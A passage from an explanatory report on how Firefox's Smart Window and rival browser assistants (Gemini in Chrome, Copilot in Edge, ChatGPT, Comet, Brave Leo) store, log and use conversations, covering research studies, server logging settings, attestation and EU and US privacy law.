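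For Smart Window, a tester could open a fake blood test result with an invented name, ask the assistant about it, and look for the name in the request to Mozilla. The same setup could show whether Firefox still sends browsing data for Memories after the user turns learning off, and whether chats with a local model stay on the computer. The tester could repeat these tests after each Firefox release.

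Firefox encrypts feedback reports separately, so a tester who intercepted one could not read it. To check its contents, the tester would have to read the code or inspect the report inside Firefox before it is encrypted.

### Studies of similar assistants

No one appears to have published a measurement of Smart Window, but researchers have tested similar products. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used mitmproxy to study ten popular AI assistant extensions for Chrome. With each one, they opened 20 websites, half of them behind a login, then requested a summary of the page and asked a question about it.

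*Big Help or Big Brother?* examined ten assistants, nine of which produced their answers through their own companies' servers. Merlin collected what users typed into web forms, including a social security number on a US tax website, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. None of the ten appeared to monitor browsing unrelated to the assistant's own features. The version published at the USENIX Security conference, under the same title, covers nine assistants.

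The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles. They posed as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horses, revealed these facts through searches and browsing, and then asked the assistants about them. In the search test, four assistants each showed signs of having profiled the user by location, age, gender, wealth and interests.

This test could work well for Smart Window. A tester could reveal an interest in horses, delete all chats and Memories, and sign in to the same Mozilla account from a fresh copy of Firefox. If the assistant then repeatedly suggested riding vacations with no new mention of horses, a server had probably kept data about the interest. If it made no such suggestions, that would prove little, because a company can keep a log without feeding it to the model. Vekaria and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when they deleted a user's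 history from the browser, they couldn't tell whether the company still had a copy.

They also couldn't observe the traffic between an assistant's server and the company running the model. A tester of Smart Window would likewise see the prompt go to Mozilla and the answer come back, but not what passed between Mozilla and Mistral.

Newer studies have the same limit. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports on a study of eight browser agents, AI systems that operate web pages for the user. The study, which appears to be *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product. Seven of the eight agents sent page details to a model on a server. It did not include Smart Window, which mostly reads pages and answers questions, so the study's vulnerability count is weak evidence about Firefox.

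In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites and recorded the traffic. They found that 17 sites shared information with at least one outside company, and three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay visits.

Mistral's chatbot was one of the 17, but the researchers did not find it sharing the prompt, the conversation's address or its identifier with outside companies. This is mildly reassuring for people who use it in Firefox's sidebar. The researchers used Chrome because it lacked Firefox's tracking protection, so Firefox might block some of the traffic they recorded.

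### What the server could log

Mozilla has also published the code for its proxy, which passes requests through LiteLLM. Several LiteLLM settings determine whether the text of a conversation stays on the server or goes to a logging service. The table is based on LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* and *config_settings*.

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `store_prompts_in_spend_logs` | Off | Saves prompts and answers in LiteLLM's database |
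| `callbacks` | None | Sends records of requests to other logging tools |
| `turn_off_message_logging` | Off | Removes prompts and answers from the records sent to those tools |
| `cache` | Off | Keeps answers for reuse when the same request comes in again |
| `maximum_spend_logs_retention_period` | None | Deletes request records after a chosen time |

LiteLLM's defaults fit Mozilla's promise, because a new installation saves no conversation text. It does record who made each request, what it cost and how many tokens it used, and it keeps these records indefinitely unless someone sets a deletion period.

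Mozilla has to get more than one setting right. Turning off prompt storage in the database doesn't stop LiteLLM from sending the text to a logging tool such as Langfuse or Datadog, if Mozilla has connected one. LiteLLM's *Logging* explains that `turn_off_message_logging` removes the text but still sends other details, such as cost.

An administrator can also turn on prompt storage from a settings page. The change takes effect immediately and overrides the configuration file. A Mozilla engineer trying to fix a fault could therefore start saving prompts without changing any public code. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this, but outsiders couldn't tell if someone had.

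Mozilla refers readers of its proxy README to a configuration file, `litellm_config.yaml`. Such a file can show the developers' initial settings, but the public service could use different ones.

Published code is also more useful when people read it, and the project gets far less scrutiny than Firefox itself. A copy of the project's GitHub page showed nine stars (a kind of bookmark) and one person watching for changes.

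An independent auditor could fill much of this gap by inspecting the live settings, databases and backups. Mozilla does not appear to have published such an audit. Mozilla's safety article describes evaluations of the models, but these test how often a model refuses harmful requests and do not check what data anyone stores.

An audit of Mozilla's servers would not cover Mistral, the model provider. Checking Mistral's promise would require access to the machines that run the model, whoever owns them. Deletion is also hard to prove, because an empty log doesn't rule out a copy somewhere else.

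### How remote attestation could help

Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software a server is running. It would let Firefox check the server before sending it anything:

1. The company publishes the server software so that outsiders can confirm it doesn't save prompts.
2. When the server starts, a secure part of its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
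4. Firefox compares the signed fingerprint with the published one, and sends the prompt only if they match.

With attestation, the user would still have to trust the chip manufacturer and the people who reviewed the software, but would depend much less on the company's privacy policy. Some rival browsers already use attestation for their assistants, but Mozilla does not appear to offer it for Smart Window.

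In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025), a Mozilla engineer who worked on the server side of the feature, then called AI Window, wrote that with the usual hosted models, data reaches the server in readable form and "you have to trust the provider's privacy policy". Nvidia's recent AI chips can protect data while a model is processing it, often with a slowdown of less than 5%. The engineer thought the main obstacle was the lack of a standard way to request this protection from a model provider, and called server-side AI "a compromise" until that changes.

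For Smart Window, both Mozilla's proxy and the provider's machines would need attestation, since both receive the full text. The fingerprint would also have to cover LiteLLM's settings. Otherwise, an administrator could turn on prompt storage after Firefox had approved the software.

The privacy techniques in Mozilla's own rules don't solve the problem. In *Data Collection*, Mozilla approves four ways to give users a guarantee that outsiders can verify:

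- **On-device processing** helps only people who run a local model.
- **End-to-end encryption** would not work, because a model on a server has to read the prompt.
- **Oblivious HTTP** would hide the account, which Mozilla needs to enforce daily limits.
- **DAP/Prio** is a way to calculate statistics across many users, so it can't deliver a question to a model.

The list does not include remote attestation. Adding it would bring Smart Window closer to the standard Mozilla sets for the rest of Firefox.

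### The legal grounds in the Privacy Notice

Users can't verify the storage promises, so they have to rely more on the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. Mozilla cites three in the Smart Window notice.

| Purpose | Contract | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating Memories | Not used | When the user asks Smart Window to remember something or deliberately gives it information | Extra features and personalization |
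| Running the assistant | What Smart Window needs in order to work | Specific tasks the user requests | Extra features and personalization |
| Maintenance and improvement | Keeping Smart Window working as intended | Chats or browsing data the user chooses to share | Better features, performance and stability |

Users' options depend on the legal ground for processing their data. They can withdraw consent at any time. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Neither right applies to processing that is necessary for a contract, although users can stop using the product.

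For the assistant, Mozilla lists all three grounds next to seven categories of data, including browsing data and location, but doesn't say which ground covers which category. A user who wanted to object to the use of their location, for example, couldn't tell from the notice whether they had that right.

For Memories, consent mainly covers what users deliberately tell the assistant, so those from ordinary browsing depend on legitimate interest.

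### What the French launch changes

The GDPR applies to Smart Window in France even though Mozilla is an American company, because Mozilla offers the product to people there. Mozilla is almost certainly the controller, because it chooses the models, decides what Firefox sends them and writes the privacy terms. A controller must be able to show that it follows the rules, so a French regulator could demand evidence that Mozilla's storage promise is being kept.

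If a provider acts as Mozilla's processor, the GDPR requires a written contract between the two. The processor must follow Mozilla's documented instructions, protect the data, get permission before using subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

The contract is unpublished, but if Mistral runs the model as Mozilla's processor, the contract must give Mozilla some right to audit Mistral. That requirement doesn't show whether Mozilla has ever used the right. If Mistral kept prompts for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal ground. If a cloud company runs the model instead, the same rules apply to that company.

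Users have a right to get a copy of their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Companies normally have one month to respond. Mozilla's *Information for EU, EEA, Swiss, California, Connecticut, Virginia and Utah users* extends the rights it lists under the GDPR and California law to all users worldwide.

If Mozilla keeps its promise, a user who requests their chat logs should receive nothing except any shared feedback that Mozilla can still identify as theirs. An unshared chat in the reply would prove that a copy exists, though an empty reply wouldn't rule one out. Users could also request their account details and usage records.

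An access request could also reveal who hosts the models. A privacy notice may describe recipients by category, roughly as Mozilla does when it refers to a "third-party" model. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that people who request access can generally learn the actual recipients of their data. A user in Lyon who has chosen Mistral Small 4 could therefore ask Mozilla which companies received their prompts. Mozilla might reply that it no longer has records of individual requests, but it should still know which company it uses for each model.

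The GDPR also restricts sending data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, defines a transfer as one organization passing data to another in a country outside the area, so a user who sends a prompt directly to a Mozilla server in the United States is not making a transfer. But if Mozilla then passes the prompt to a provider in the United States, it would need a legal basis for that transfer, such as an EU decision that recognizes the recipient's protections as adequate, or standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission.

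Mozilla doesn't state in the Smart Window notice where its or the providers' servers are, or what basis it uses for data transfers. Its other notices also apply and may cover transfers in general, but a French user would still have trouble finding out where a particular prompt goes.

A user who thinks Mozilla has broken these rules can complain for free to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL can demand documents, inspect systems and order a company to stop a violation. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Users can also seek compensation in court, but they would need evidence of a violation, which is hard to get from outside the company.

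### Memories about health and beliefs

Memories may be the weakest part of Smart Window under European law. The GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Legitimate interest is not enough to process such data, so in a case like this a company would normally need the user's explicit consent.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it applied similar reasoning to website visits. A list of page titles about chemotherapy or a particular mosque could easily meet this test.

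Mozilla's filter for sensitive Memories comes too late to avoid this, because the law already applies to processing the page titles and searches, even if that takes seconds and Mozilla stores nothing. Of the topics Mozilla names for the filter, only health is clearly on the GDPR's list of special categories.

Mozilla could reasonably argue that users consent to this when they turn on Smart Window and choose what it learns from, if the setup screen in France explained the sensitive topics and left the boxes unticked. It's FOSS saw both boxes ticked during setup in May, before the French launch. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Unless Mozilla changed the screen for France, it would probably need another justification.

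An unticked box with a clear explanation would largely solve the problem, at the cost of fewer people using Memories.

Regulators are paying attention to related products. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy reports that the CNIL has published a note on data protection in agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). British, Spanish and Singaporean authorities have also commented on it.

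### False privacy promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false privacy promises. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

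The FTC could consider advertising as well as the documents that users accept. This helps users because the promise that providers keep nothing appears only in support articles and the joint announcement. The promise might be hard to enforce as part of the user's contract with Mozilla, but it could still be deceptive if it were false. Mistral AI published the joint announcement on its own website under both companies' names, so it would have trouble blaming Mozilla for the wording.

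Mozilla contrasts itself with "most AI assistants" on its product page, under the heading "Your chats stay private". The page doesn't mention an exception for chats shared as feedback, but this is unlikely to cause legal trouble because users see a form before they share one. Secretly logging ordinary chats would be a much clearer basis for legal action.

The FTC brought a similar case against Avast, a security software company that had promised to protect people from online tracking while a subsidiary sold their browsing data. In 2024, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. Having a nonprofit parent probably wouldn't exempt Mozilla Corporation from such a case, because the FTC's exemption for nonprofits doesn't normally cover commercial subsidiaries.

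Individuals can't sue under the federal law that the FTC enforces, but they can report a company to the FTC or to their state's attorney general. Some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits. In Canada, users can complain to the federal Privacy Commissioner, and competition law forbids misleading claims to the public.

The practical difficulty everywhere is that someone has to discover that the promise was false. That would most likely take a whistleblower, a data breach or a lawsuit that forces the company to hand over its records.

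### What happens when the terms change

Mozilla can change the Smart Window notice by posting a new version, and it decides for itself which changes are "substantive" enough to announce more prominently. It doesn't promise a minimum warning period or let users keep the old terms. A user who disagrees can turn Smart Window off.

In the Smart Window Terms, Mozilla promises to notify users if it introduces or changes usage limits, discontinues the feature or revokes a person's access. The Terms don't include a separate rule for changes to the Terms themselves.

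These clauses can't override the law. In Europe, Mozilla would have to tell users about any new purpose before using their data for it, and get fresh consent if that purpose depends on consent. In the United States, the FTC has long maintained that a company can't quietly apply weaker privacy terms to data it collected under stronger ones.

That protection for old data should rarely matter for Smart Window, since Mozilla is not supposed to have any old chats. Reopened chats are an exception because continuing one resends its earlier messages. If Mozilla began storing prompts next year, it could also receive messages from this year when someone continued an old chat. Starting a new chat would be safer after any change to the storage rules.

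Mozilla has published summaries of earlier changes to its general Firefox notice. In one, Mozilla said it had added Shake to Summarize and a link to an updated list of its service providers and partners. If that list covers Smart Window, it would be a natural place to name the company that hosts each model.

Public pressure can also work faster than a regulator. In February 2025 Mozilla introduced its first terms of use for Firefox, and many users read one clause as giving it rights over whatever they typed. Mozilla then clarified in *Introducing a terms of use and updated privacy notice for Firefox* that the license gave it no ownership of users' data and no right to use it beyond what the privacy notice describes. A company that markets itself on privacy has a lot to lose from such disputes. Users could react because they could read the clause, but they would have no similar warning if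 a server began saving prompts.

### Complaints so far

No regulator appears to have commented publicly on Smart Window, and there is no sign of a formal complaint. The feature is still in beta and did not become available in France until September 2026, so the lack of statements or complaints is weak evidence that it complies with the law.

Mozilla has faced a complaint about another Firefox feature. Reuters' *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking* (2024) reports that the Austrian advocacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that Mozilla had turned on "privacy preserving attribution", a system for measuring advertising, without asking users.

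Smart Window is in a stronger position on this point because users have to turn it on. A similar complaint would more likely focus on Memories, where Firefox may use a pre-ticked box and start with two months of earlier browsing.

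## How Chrome, Edge and the AI companies' browsers handle conversations

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity all save conversations with their browser assistants on their own servers by default and link them to the user's account. They differ in how long they keep a conversation, whether they train on it and who can read it. OpenAI closed its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in August 2026 and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome.

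### What a server-side history does

When a user continues a conversation in Smart Window, Firefox resends the earlier messages from the user's computer. With Gemini or ChatGPT, the company's server retrieves them from the copy saved in the user's account.

When conversations are stored on a server, someone can start one on a laptop and continue it on a phone, and a broken laptop doesn't destroy it. The server can also work while the user's computer is off. Google's assistant, for example, can carry out tasks in a remote browser that Google runs, a feature available only to people who let Google save their activity.

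A stored history also lets the company personalize answers with facts from old chats. In Microsoft's example, a user who once mentioned a business trip to Japan later asks what to pack, and Copilot might suggest travel tips. Memories in Smart Window work similarly, but the user has to build up a new set on each computer.

The same stored copy creates risks. The company can train on it, employees can read it, a court can demand it and an intruder can steal it. The conversation is also harder to delete, because the company may have other copies in backups, safety logs and training data, and may delete each on a different schedule.

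End-to-end encryption, which Firefox uses to sync bookmarks, would reduce these risks. But the company's server could then no longer search old conversations for useful facts, so the user's device would have to.

### Gemini in Chrome

When someone uses Gemini in Chrome, Google collects the address and content of the current tab and any other tabs the user has shared with the assistant, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it. If the user asks for a page they visited earlier, Google also collects the relevant addresses from their history. Google warns that some of the page content may not be visible to the user. Web pages often contain such text, for example in collapsed sections or the rest of a long email thread.

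What Google does next with the conversation depends mainly on the "Keep activity" setting. If it is on, Google saves the user's prompts, the answers and information from the websites involved to the user's Gemini Apps activity, a list the user can review and delete. Google deletes entries automatically after 18 months, unless the user changes this to 3 months, 36 months or never.

Google treats the content of web pages differently, logging it to the user's account "temporarily" in a log that doesn't appear in the activity list. That is better than keeping every page for 18 months, but Google doesn't specify how long "temporarily" is, and users can't check the log to find out. Google also says that information from websites goes into the activity list, and it isn't obvious how the two statements fit together. Google may mean that the list includes the page's address while the full text goes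 into the temporary log.

While the setting is on, Google also uses saved activity to train its AI models. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of chats. They judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but this doesn't remove names the user typed. Google advises people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

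The main weakness of "Keep activity" is that it controls both storage and training. A user can't keep last month's chats to reopen them without also letting Google train on them. Google separates the two for audio recordings, so it could presumably do the same for text.

With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. It uses chats from the last 24 hours as context for answers and says it keeps them for the remaining time to recover from system failures and protect users. It doesn't train on these chats unless the user sends feedback, but human reviewers may read them for safety reasons. Google also keeps temporary chats, which users can start one at a time, for 72 hours and doesn't train on them.

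When the setting is off, Gemini loses access to the remote browser and to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs. A remote task that runs for days may need a lasting record, but Google could let Gemini answer a question about one email without keeping an 18-month history.

Users can easily undo this protection by giving feedback. If a user with the setting off rates an answer, Google can collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploaded files, even if they meant to comment only on that answer. Google can keep reviewed feedback and the associated chats for up to three years, three times as long as Mozilla keeps feedback on Smart Window.

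Users can't turn off some kinds of processing. Google says that its Gemini settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. It also keeps some records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google account.

Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes. It reduces the location stored with a chat to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users. A chat can still reveal a more precise location if the user or the assistant mentions a particular street.

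Google Ireland is the provider in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but the notice doesn't set a shorter storage period there. Google relies on legitimate interest, not consent, to train models on the chats of people in the EU and the UK, though it relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature.

Different terms may apply to people who sign in with a work or school account. Google sets these out in its privacy information for Workspace.

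### Copilot in Microsoft Edge

In May 2026, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode, a special way of browsing in Edge, and built its features into the ordinary browser. *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* (Jungco, 2026) lists reasoning across several tabs and the use of browsing history among these features. On 18 August, Microsoft began moving people to an updated Copilot app with different privacy terms. The assistant in the browser is still called Copilot in Edge.

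People have to sign in with a personal Microsoft account to use it. According to Microsoft's guide, Copilot may use the current page, open tabs, browsing history and recent conversations, depending on the question. Microsoft's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge* also lists screenshots among the shared data.

When a question has nothing to do with the open page, Edge still uses the page's address and title, but not its content. Microsoft's example of such a question is a request for help planning a trip to Cannon Beach, Oregon. If the open page is titled "How to file for divorce", Microsoft could receive that title along with a question about hotels.

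Users can prevent this by turning off "Allow Copilot to read context clues on the web". The one switch covers the page, its title, the open tabs and the history, so users can't use it to share the current page but withhold their history.

The first time a user opens Copilot in Edge, it either tells them that it will use information from the browser or asks for permission, depending on the region. Microsoft doesn't list the regions in the guide. Copilot probably asks for permission in the EU, since European law more often requires consent.

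Microsoft promises that it never saves browsing context in the conversation history, which contains only the prompt and the answer. But if the user asks for a summary of a page, the answer is a condensed copy of that page, and Microsoft saves it. The promise also covers only the conversation history, so it doesn't rule out a short-lived copy of the browsing context in another log.

Microsoft's rules for training have improved. In its privacy article for the updated app, Microsoft says it doesn't use prompts, responses or file contents to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Copilot runs on. It may use optional feedback to improve Copilot, but not to train those models.

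This promise is less certain to cover the browser, because Microsoft limits the article to the Copilot app on the web, desktop and mobile devices and doesn't mention Edge. The same rules probably apply to Edge, since the browser and the app use the same kind of account and appear to be versions of one service.

People who still have the older app have weaker privacy terms. Microsoft stores their conversations for 18 months by default and trains on them unless the user opts out. It makes exceptions for minors and for six countries, which include Brazil and South Korea but no EU country. Employees may review some conversations, and users can't opt out of this review. Microsoft says it needs human review to investigate suspected violations of its rules.

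The updated terms are stricter only in some respects. Microsoft now says that it keeps conversations so that users can return to them "at any time", and it doesn't repeat the 18-month limit, so chats that a user never deletes will probably stay. The newer articles on data use and privacy controls also don't describe who may review conversations, so human review may continue.

Copilot differs most from Gemini in advertising. People without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see ads in Copilot. Generic ads depend on the latest part of the current conversation, while personalized ads might also draw on chat history and saved memories. Copilot chats can also affect what users see on Bing, Edge and Microsoft's news site MSN. For example, someone who discusses vacation ideas with Copilot may later find travel articles on MSN. Users can turn off ad personalization and the sharing of chats with these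 services, using separate switches. Microsoft doesn't show personalized ads in Copilot to anyone under 18.

Work accounts have stronger protection. When employees sign in with one, Microsoft doesn't use what they share with Copilot to train the model, and their organization can decide whether Copilot may read web pages. People who use both a work and a personal account in Edge may want to check which one is active before asking about anything sensitive.

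### ChatGPT after Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described it as part of the company's plan to grow from an app into a broader computing platform. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has since withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users instead to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome.

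The replacements have access to different data. The built-in browser doesn't use the person's Chrome profile, so it starts without their Chrome history or logins. The extension works inside Chrome and can use sites where the person has already signed in, such as Gmail.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* sets out the rules for the extension branded as Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer tasks. The rules for the ChatGPT-branded extension are probably the same or very similar. By default, the assistant asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site once, allow it permanently or refuse. It also asks every time it wants to use the browsing history, and the user cannot allow this permanently, which is stricter than Microsoft's single switch for history.

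Chrome itself gives the extension much broader powers. During installation, the user may have to let it read and change data on all websites and see the browsing history from all their signed-in devices. OpenAI's software then restricts the extension to the narrower rules, so the user has to trust that software to work.

OpenAI says it doesn't keep a separate, complete record of what the extension does in Chrome. It stores browsing activity only when that activity becomes part of a conversation, for example as text from a page, a screenshot or a summary. OpenAI may therefore keep page text with the chat, whereas Microsoft leaves it out of the conversation history.

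Ordinary ChatGPT chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy removes them, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Gemini, by contrast, deletes chats automatically after 18 months.

Whether OpenAI trains on conversations depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is normally on for personal accounts and off for business accounts. Unlike Google's "Keep activity", it doesn't affect chat history, so a user can opt out of training and keep old conversations. OpenAI's data controls also apply to web content that enters a conversation. If someone leaves the setting on and asks about a patient portal, OpenAI could presumably train on the text of the result as well as the question.

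OpenAI did not train on the pages people browsed in Atlas by default. Users had to turn on an additional setting, "Include web browsing", which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes as available only to people who already allowed training on their chats. Even then, OpenAI left out pages whose owners had blocked its web crawler. Permission to train on chats in a user's ChatGPT account also applied to their chats in Atlas.

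OpenAI's authorized staff and contractors can also view conversations in some cases, such as to investigate abuse or handle a support request. For private questions, users can start a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in their history. OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety monitoring, according to a summary of OpenAI's terms by the security company Magic Mirror Security. Google keeps temporary chats for three days.

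### Comet

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched the Comet browser in July 2025. Under the terms it published that year, ordinary browsing history, cookies and passwords stayed on the device. When the assistant needed a page to answer a question, Comet sent the relevant content to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity saved the conversation in the user's account so the user could reopen it on the website or on a phone.

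A setting called "AI data retention" allowed Perplexity to use people's searches to improve its models. It was on by default for personal accounts, but users could turn it off. Despite the setting's name, turning it off did not delete saved conversations. Perplexity did not train its models on business customers' data.

In a podcast in April 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the company was building a browser partly to learn what people do outside its own app, which would help it show them more relevant ads. Keeping the browsing history on the device limits how much Perplexity can learn this way, but the company still receives users' questions to the assistant.

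These terms are more than a year old and AI browsers change quickly, so anyone who uses Comet now should check the current privacy notice, and especially the training setting, before asking it about anything personal.

### Deleting a chat about a medical page

Suppose a user has a hospital's page about epilepsy drugs open in a tab. They ask the assistant whether people who take one of these drugs can drive, and delete the chat the next day. They are signed in to a personal account, haven't changed any settings and haven't sent feedback. The table shows what could remain after the deletion.

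| Assistant | What can remain | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | The deleted chat | Google's servers | Usually about two months, and up to six in backups |
| Gemini in Chrome | The text of the page | A log in the Google account | "Temporarily" |
| Gemini in Chrome | A copy of the chat, if a reviewer has already seen it | Google, disconnected from the account | Up to three years |
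| Copilot in Edge | The deleted chat | Microsoft's servers | No stated period |
| Copilot in Edge | Any saved memory based on the chat | The user's Copilot settings | Until the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT extension | The deleted chat, with any page text in it | OpenAI's servers | Normally up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT extension | Any saved memory based on the chat | The ChatGPT account | Until the user deletes it |
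| Comet (2025 terms) | The deleted chat | Perplexity's servers | Unclear, though Perplexity promised deletion within 30 days of closing an account |

The two-month and six-month periods come from Google's general policy on deleted data. The 30-day period for ChatGPT is OpenAI's standard, which Magic Mirror Security also reports. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations.

The three-year copy at Google looks the worst but is also the least likely, because Google reviews only a subset of chats and this one was in the account for a single day. If a reviewer did see it, the user can't get it back. Google has disconnected the copy from the account to protect the user's identity, so deleting their activity doesn't delete the copy.

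With "Keep activity" off, Google would have kept the chat for 72 hours, and the user would not have needed to delete anything. For someone who often asks about their health, turning this setting off once is more reliable than remembering to delete each chat.

Edge doesn't save the text of the hospital's page in the conversation history, but it does save the question and the answer, which probably contain the name of the drug and the word "epilepsy". Until the user deletes the chat, Microsoft might also use it to personalize ads, if the app's advertising rules apply in the browser and the user has ad personalization on. Microsoft designed the older Copilot not to personalize ordinary chats based on health information, but Microsoft doesn't repeat this in its newer article on privacy controls.

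Saved memories are easy to overlook because they are separate from the chat. If an assistant has noted that the user takes epilepsy medication, deleting the conversation may not delete the note. In Copilot, the user can find these notes under "Saved memories" in the personalization settings. Turning the feature off stops new notes but doesn't delete existing ones. Turning off personalization based on chat history does delete the inferences drawn from that history, but Microsoft takes 30 days to remove the data and cancels the deletion if the user turns the setting back on in that time.

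People who want to remove everything at once can use Microsoft's privacy dashboard. *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes how to export the whole history as a file and then delete it. The dashboard has separate entries for the Copilot app and Copilot in programs such as Word, so a user may have to do this twice.

If a former Atlas user had the same conversation in that browser in July 2026, Atlas could also have created a "browser memory" from the hospital's page. OpenAI warns that deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete these memories, and that users shouldn't assume uninstalling Atlas does. It directs requests about old Atlas data to its privacy portal or support staff.

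In all four cases, the browser's ordinary history still lists the hospital's page. If the user syncs that history, the company that runs the sync service may have a copy too. The user has to delete the visit separately.

### The court order that suspended deletion at OpenAI

OpenAI's 30-day limit did not apply for part of 2025. In May, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence.

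Chats that users deleted disappeared from their accounts, but OpenAI had to keep copies. The order also covered temporary chats, which people had presumably chosen to avoid leaving a lasting record. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the ones it had already set aside.

Atlas launched the following month, so the order did not affect conversations in that browser. No similar order appears to have changed how long Google, Microsoft or Perplexity keeps conversations with its browser assistant.

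The order did not cover business customers with a zero data retention agreement, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. OpenAI had promised people with ordinary accounts only later deletion, and the court was able to suspend that promise without their agreement.

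## How Brave, DuckDuckGo and Apple limit what they store

Brave, DuckDuckGo and Apple promise, as Mozilla does, not to keep conversations on their servers by default. All three also process at least some requests on secure hardware that prevents the machine's operator from reading the text. Mozilla does not appear to offer this for Smart Window.

The hardware feature is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It is an isolated part of a processor with memory that the rest of the computer can't read, even if an intruder controls the operating system. Ordinary processors had enclaves first, and Nvidia has since added them to the chips that run AI models. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how a private chat with a model inside one can work:

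1. The user's device and the enclave agree on a secret key for the conversation.
2. The enclave uses remote attestation to prove that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in its protected mode.
3. The device encrypts and signs each message and adds a number that it uses only once, so nobody can record a message and replay it later.

The provider's machines still receive every message, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

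### Brave's Leo

Brave released Leo, its browser's assistant, to all users in November 2023 and made Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral model, Leo's default two months later. Mistral's models were already in a privacy-focused browser more than two years before the Mozilla partnership.

For most models, Leo works much like Smart Window. The browser sends the question, the conversation so far and any page content it needs to Brave's server. Brave's browser privacy notice says the company collects no identifiers that could be linked to the user, such as an IP address. Brave doesn't keep prompts or answers, or train models on them. The saved copy of a chat is encrypted and stored on the user's device.

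As a small exception, Brave discloses that it may cache large prompts to improve performance and that it deletes them "within minutes". Mistral's description of zero data retention doesn't mention this kind of short-lived copy.

Leo can also search the user's browsing. In tab history mode, the browser sends the titles, addresses and relevant passages of matching pages. To organize tabs, it sends the titles and addresses of open tabs, except in Private windows. Brave doesn't describe anything like Memories in the notice. If a user clears the browsing history, Brave also removes the associated page content from saved chats, whereas Firefox keeps the Memories inferred from deleted pages.

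Mozilla handles feedback more carefully than Brave does. According to the notice, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Leo sends Brave the full text of the conversation, and including the current website is optional. Mozilla shows a preview and waits for the user to press Submit. Both companies keep the feedback for a year.

### Who runs Leo's models

In *Erratic Behavior of Leo AI*, a thread on Brave's forum, a user asks whether Brave hosts all of Leo's models. Someone who appears to be on Brave's staff replies that it does, and adds that, unlike the others, the DeepSeek model hosted "through Near AI" is verifiably private.

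The "yes" can't be literally true of every model. NEAR AI is a separate company, and Brave also lists Anthropic's Claude among Leo's models. Anthropic doesn't release Claude for download, so either Anthropic or a cloud company it has authorized must run it. Brave may mean that it manages the service through its own cloud account.

The host matters because outside companies have kept Leo chats before. According to an older description from Discus, Anthropic kept chats with its models for 30 days. Brave's notice no longer lists that exception, which suggests Brave has since obtained better terms. But the notice gives no separate retention period for outside providers, so anyone who chooses Claude in Leo has to assume that Brave's promise covers their chats.

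Users of Brave's Leo assistant can avoid the question of what Brave stores by connecting their own model. According to TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review*, this can be a local model running through Ollama or a remote service. The review also says that Leo reads pages without uploading anything to a third-party server. That is true with a local model, but with Brave's standard models the page content goes to Brave's server and, in some cases, on to another company.

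### Leo's encrypted chats

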